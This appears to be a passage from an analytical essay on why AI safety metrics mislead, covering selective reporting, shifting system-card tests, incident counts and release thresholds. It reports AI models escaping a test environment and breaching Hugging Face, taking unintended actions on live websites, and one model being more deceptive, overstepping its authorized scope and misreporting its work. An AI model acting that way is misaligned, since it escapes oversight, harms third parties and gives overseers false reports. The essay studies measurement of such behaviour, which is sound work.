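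Nobody knows the percentages. The three published scores of 60 could be 30% of a group of ten or all of a group of three, and they would look the same either way. The analyst has to get d from another source or assume a shape for the distribution of scores, and that assumption then largely determines the answer.

Outside information can help separate real change from changes in reporting. If a law forced all 20 developers to report, the published average would drop from 82.5 to 75 without any developer becoming less safe, and the size of the drop would show how selective reporting had been. Researchers can also score some non-reporters themselves, as Wan and colleagues did. They could also prepare their own reports on a few companies that do report, which would show how many points a company gains just by writing its own.

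### Tests that change between system cards

Developers decide not only whether to report but also which tests to include. They publish most of their safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Suppose a developer runs five tests each year and publishes the best three results:

| | All five results | Average of all five | Average of the best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 92, 90, 85, 70, 60 | 79 | 89 |
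| New model | 88, 86, 84, 80, 75 | 83 | 86 |

The new model does better overall, but the published average falls. With other numbers, the average could rise even though the new model does worse overall. Developers may also drop a test for good reasons, for example because every recent model passes it.

OpenAI's recent cards illustrate how hard it can be to follow a test from one model to the next. In September 2026, in the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed two tests of whether the model deceives users, one about coding and one with a broken search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has a section called "Blocker Deception". A new heading like this could mean a new test, an old test with a new name or a stricter version of an old one. Readers need different information in each case:

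| What happened to the test | What makes the two cards comparable |
|---|---|
| Added | The old model's result on the new test |
| Dropped | The new model's result on the old test |
| Renamed | A statement that nothing else changed |
| Redefined | The old model's saved answers, scored under the new definition |

OpenAI did compare the two models on its alignment tests. The tests run on both are a natural fixed set for tracking a trend, which should exclude tests that appear in only one card. The OpenAI card also separates tests used to assess dangerous capabilities from "additional informational assessments". If OpenAI moved a test from the first group to the second, it would stay in the card but might no longer affect decisions about the model.

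Anthropic likewise compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6. Its next system cards are likely to have a larger break in comparability, because Anthropic disconnected its internal evaluations from the internet after Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Tests that relied on live websites will presumably have to be dropped or rebuilt.

Outsiders could do much of this work themselves if developers released the result for each item. Suppose an old model passed 80 of 100 prompts, and the developer then removed 30 prompts and reported that its new model passed 60 of the remaining 70. The published rate rises from 80% to 86%. If the item-level results show that the old model passed 63 of those 70 prompts, it scored 90% on them, so the new model did worse.

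*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing standardized data on each test item should become the norm. It gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and its harder version, MMLU-Pro. Models from after June 2024 tended to score higher on MMLU-Pro than models from before November 2023 had scored on MMLU. The averages alone can't show how much of that difference comes from better models and how much from leaked questions. To demonstrate that item-level releases are practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, with the exact input and settings for each response.

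Publishing test items makes leaks more likely, and the answers to safety tests may themselves be dangerous. A developer could avoid both problems by publishing only an ID for each prompt and whether each model passed. Outsiders could then compare models on the items they share, but couldn't check the judge's decisions. Voluntary release also doesn't solve the original problem, because developers with poor results have the least reason to take part.

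### Counting incidents

Counting the harm that AI systems cause in the real world might seem to avoid the problems of tests altogether. But an incident enters a count only if someone notices it and records it:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share recorded

All three can change from year to year, as in this invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 300 million |
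| Serious incidents per million conversations | 2 | 1 |
| Serious incidents | 200 | 300 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 |

Recorded incidents triple, but actual incidents rise by 50% and the risk in each conversation halves. The number of actual incidents matters to anyone concerned about total harm, while the risk per conversation is more useful for judging whether the models have become safer.

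To estimate the risk per conversation, researchers need to know how much a model is used, but Wan and colleagues found that no company publishes detailed usage statistics for its flagship model. The number of users is a rough substitute, but it doesn't reflect changes in how much each person relies on a model or what they use it for. An agent that works for hours with access to someone's files has more chances to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question.

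The share of incidents that developers record is probably rising too. After two of its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring to most internal and external uses of its frontier models (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It will presumably now catch incidents that it would have missed a year earlier. A developer that monitors less will report fewer incidents, so comparing developers by their incident counts could reward weaker monitoring.

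Lawsuit counts have a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute notes that wrongful-death cases against AI companies have multiplied, which may reflect more deaths, more users or more families who know they can sue. Evidence cutoffs can also delay an incident's effect on scores. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its July 2026 edition on 3 June, so the Hugging Face breach can affect grades only in a later edition. Researchers should therefore date incidents by when they happened and keep adding newly discovered incidents to past years' totals, as the compilers of mass-killing records do.

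Incidents too serious to go unnoticed would make a better anchor than a total count, because nearly all of them should be recorded every year. Cases like the Hugging Face breach may qualify, although outsiders often depend on the developer or the victim to disclose them. Such incidents are also rare, so a rise from one a year to three could easily be chance, and their number may not rise and fall with that of the less serious harms that affect far more people.

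### A stricter bar or a worse model

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Someone tracking AI safety could take this as a sign that models are getting worse or that OpenAI has become stricter. The way to tell is to apply both the old and the new requirements to both models. Here is an invented example with a single safety score:

| | Old requirement: 85 | New requirement: 90 |
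|---|---|---|
| Old model, scoring 88 | Pass | Fail |
| New model, scoring 86 | Pass | Fail |

The new model is slightly worse than the old one, but it fails the release requirement only because the requirement went up. If it had scored 80, it would have failed under either requirement.

There is evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra really was worse in some ways. It did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, also describes it as more prone than earlier models to deception and to going beyond its task.

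OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models when a task got difficult, but it fell short on staying within its authorized scope and on reporting its work accurately. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. Whether the model was worse overall therefore depends on how much weight each behaviour gets, as with any composite score.

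OpenAI also became stricter around the same time. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger safeguards after both the Hugging Face breach and early signs that Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It also required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and said these requirements were slowing its releases.

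The model got worse on some measures while the requirements got tighter, so either change, or both, could be why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could find out by checking GPT-6.1 Astra's results against its requirements from before July, and GPT-6 Astra's results against the requirements that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

Stricter release requirements can also distort the trend in published scores. Suppose a developer trains four models that score 80, 84, 90 and 94, and publishes results only for those it releases. If it requires a score of 75, it releases all four, and the published average is 87. If it requires 88, it releases only two, and the published average rises to 92 even though the models are the same.

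Something similar may already affect the Astra series. A chart of released models would go straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, leaving out the weaker results of the shelved model between them. To keep the record complete, OpenAI would have to publish that model's results on the same tests.
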